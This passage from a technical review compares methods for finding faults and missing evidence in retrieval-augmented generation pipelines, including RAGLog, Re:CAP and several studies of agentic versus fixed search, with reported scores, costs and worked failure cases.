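All of these tests require someone to know the right passages in advance, which is impossible for most users' questions. Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog, a tool that looks for faults using only the record of what each stage received and returned. It combines fixed rules, similarity scores and short checks by a small language model. On the 1,500 ordinary runs, its F1 score for identifying faulty stages was 0.73, compared with 0.58 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex, two general coding agents given the same logs. It takes about five seconds and costs about half a cent per run.

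This check takes little enough compute to run on every question and is accurate enough to choose which runs a person should examine. But the logs cover only what happens after a question arrives, from query rewriting to generation, so they can't show that indexing missed a document last month.

In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, look for missing evidence by searching for it:

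1. A language model lists the topics that the pipeline's answer and retrieved documents already cover.
2. It writes five questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing.
3. The pipeline's own search retrieves up to 50 documents for each question.
4. A language model labels each new document as a new topic, a new part of a known topic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory.
5. The process repeats up to three times, or until it finds nothing new.

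On questions that require two to four linked facts, Re:CAP found 90% of the known evidence after looking at an average of 238 documents, while the top 500 results from a combined keyword and embedding search contained 77%. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, 21% of the relevant documents that Re:CAP found were not in the top 500 results of keyword search, embedding search or the two combined. People compared 123 such documents, mostly from that collection, with the original answers and judged that 79% added relevant information. In two live systems with private collections, the figure was 74% of 180 documents.

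The method makes 250 to 500 language-model calls per question, at a cost of $0.59 to $2.05 in the main tests, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it for periodic checks on a sample. It also finds only what the index contains.

Re:CAP has another weakness when rules change. Its topics are kinds of information, such as "how long the company keeps recordings", not particular values. If the first answer gives 24 months, that topic is already covered, so the memo would count as redundant or contradictory, and the method discards contradictory documents. It would be more likely to report the chat thread, since open complaints are a new part of the topic. A team worried about superseded documents could change step 4 to keep the contradictory ones and show them to a person.

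### Does searching again remove these failures?

An agent can do something similar while answering by searching again when the first results look inadequate. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a well-controlled test of whether this helps. It compares an agent with a fixed pipeline that uses the same search, cross-encoder and generator (Claude Sonnet 5). The fixed pipeline searched with several versions of the question and passed on the top 15 passages. The agent chose its own searches and received five passages from each.

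On 120 questions about government archives, the agent scored 4.21 out of 5 and the fixed pipeline 4.12, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent did better on 41 questions, the fixed pipeline did better on 44, and they tied on 35. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two runs of the same pipeline would also differ on some questions. But when GPT-5.5 compared the two answers to each question, along with their cited passages, and chose one, the chosen answers averaged 4.36, so some of the differences were real.

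The agent helped most when its first search failed. On the 18 questions where it found the right document only in a later search, it scored 0.54 points higher on average than the fixed pipeline. One question was about an order passed "on the ninth day of the fifth month". The relevant document was in two chunks. The fixed pipeline kept only one chunk per document when merging results, and it kept the wrong one. The agent retrieved the same chunk at first, then put the date back into its query and found the other.

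The same freedom led the agent to a wrong answer on another question. When asked how much customs revenue officials had actually transferred to Fujian, it began searching for the total allocated. It found a later, separate transfer, added three amounts together and answered 1,100,000 taels (a unit of silver). The fixed pipeline gave the correct figure, 340,000. Each amount the agent used had support in a document, so nothing prompted it to search again.

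Other comparisons differ on how much agents help. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* found that an agent was slightly better than a fixed pipeline at rewriting questions (average nDCG@10 0.556 versus 0.528) but worse at refining the results. The agent, which had no re-ranker, scored 0.439, while the fixed pipeline scored 0.495 with rewriting and a re-ranker. The agent searched again for only 10% of questions, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much as the fixed pipeline.

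*AgenticRAG* (2026) reports much larger gains for an agent that could also open documents and search within them. On the BRIGHT benchmark, the agent ranked a correct document first 49.6% of the time, 21.8 percentage points more than the best embedding search, but used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search. On questions about company finances, it answered 92% correctly, within two points of its score when given the right documents. Agents therefore seem to help most when the question's wording is a poor guide to the right document, and least when a fixed pipeline already rewrites questions and re-ranks well.

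Levy and colleagues compared four complete pipelines on a mixture of three question sets. Two of the pipelines, BALANCED and MAX-RELIABLE, are agentic, with three rounds of checking the evidence or the answer.

| Pipeline | nDCG@10 | Faithfulness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 s |
| STANDARD | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 s |
| BALANCED | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 s |
| MAX-RELIABLE | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 s |

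The agentic pipelines gave more faithful answers but were slower and ranked documents slightly worse. The pipelines also differed in their answer prompts, which may explain part of the gain in faithfulness. In a separate test, adding an agentic loop to a strong retrieval pipeline barely improved faithfulness, and faithfulness was highest with the checks for hallucination and answer quality turned off. A failed check triggers a correction, which can remove good evidence, and in one case the correction removed 14 of 15 chunks.

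The choice of model can matter more than the design of the search. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) built agents that write cited reports and tested changes to them on 15 topics, scoring the results on a three-point scale. Replacing GPT-5.6-Sol, the model that wrote the reports, with weaker models lowered the score by 0.40 to 1.07 points. Ten of twelve changes to the pipeline's structure changed the score by less than 0.07. Citation quality was the weakest area, averaging 0.17 out of 2.

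Such comparisons can depend heavily on which language model is the judge. In this study, one system beat a baseline 17.5% of the time with one judge and 45% of the time with another, on the same 20 topics.

None of these comparisons tests whether an agent notices that a rule has changed. According to Tang and colleagues, researchers evaluate agentic systems almost entirely on six public question sets, and the field lacks a test with a private or growing collection. In the call-recordings example, the handbook page gives a clear figure that answers the question, so an agent has no obvious reason to search again unless it is told to look for later changes and exceptions before answering. A second search for "changes to call recording rules" might bring up the memo despite the scanning errors, but only if the memo had reached the index.
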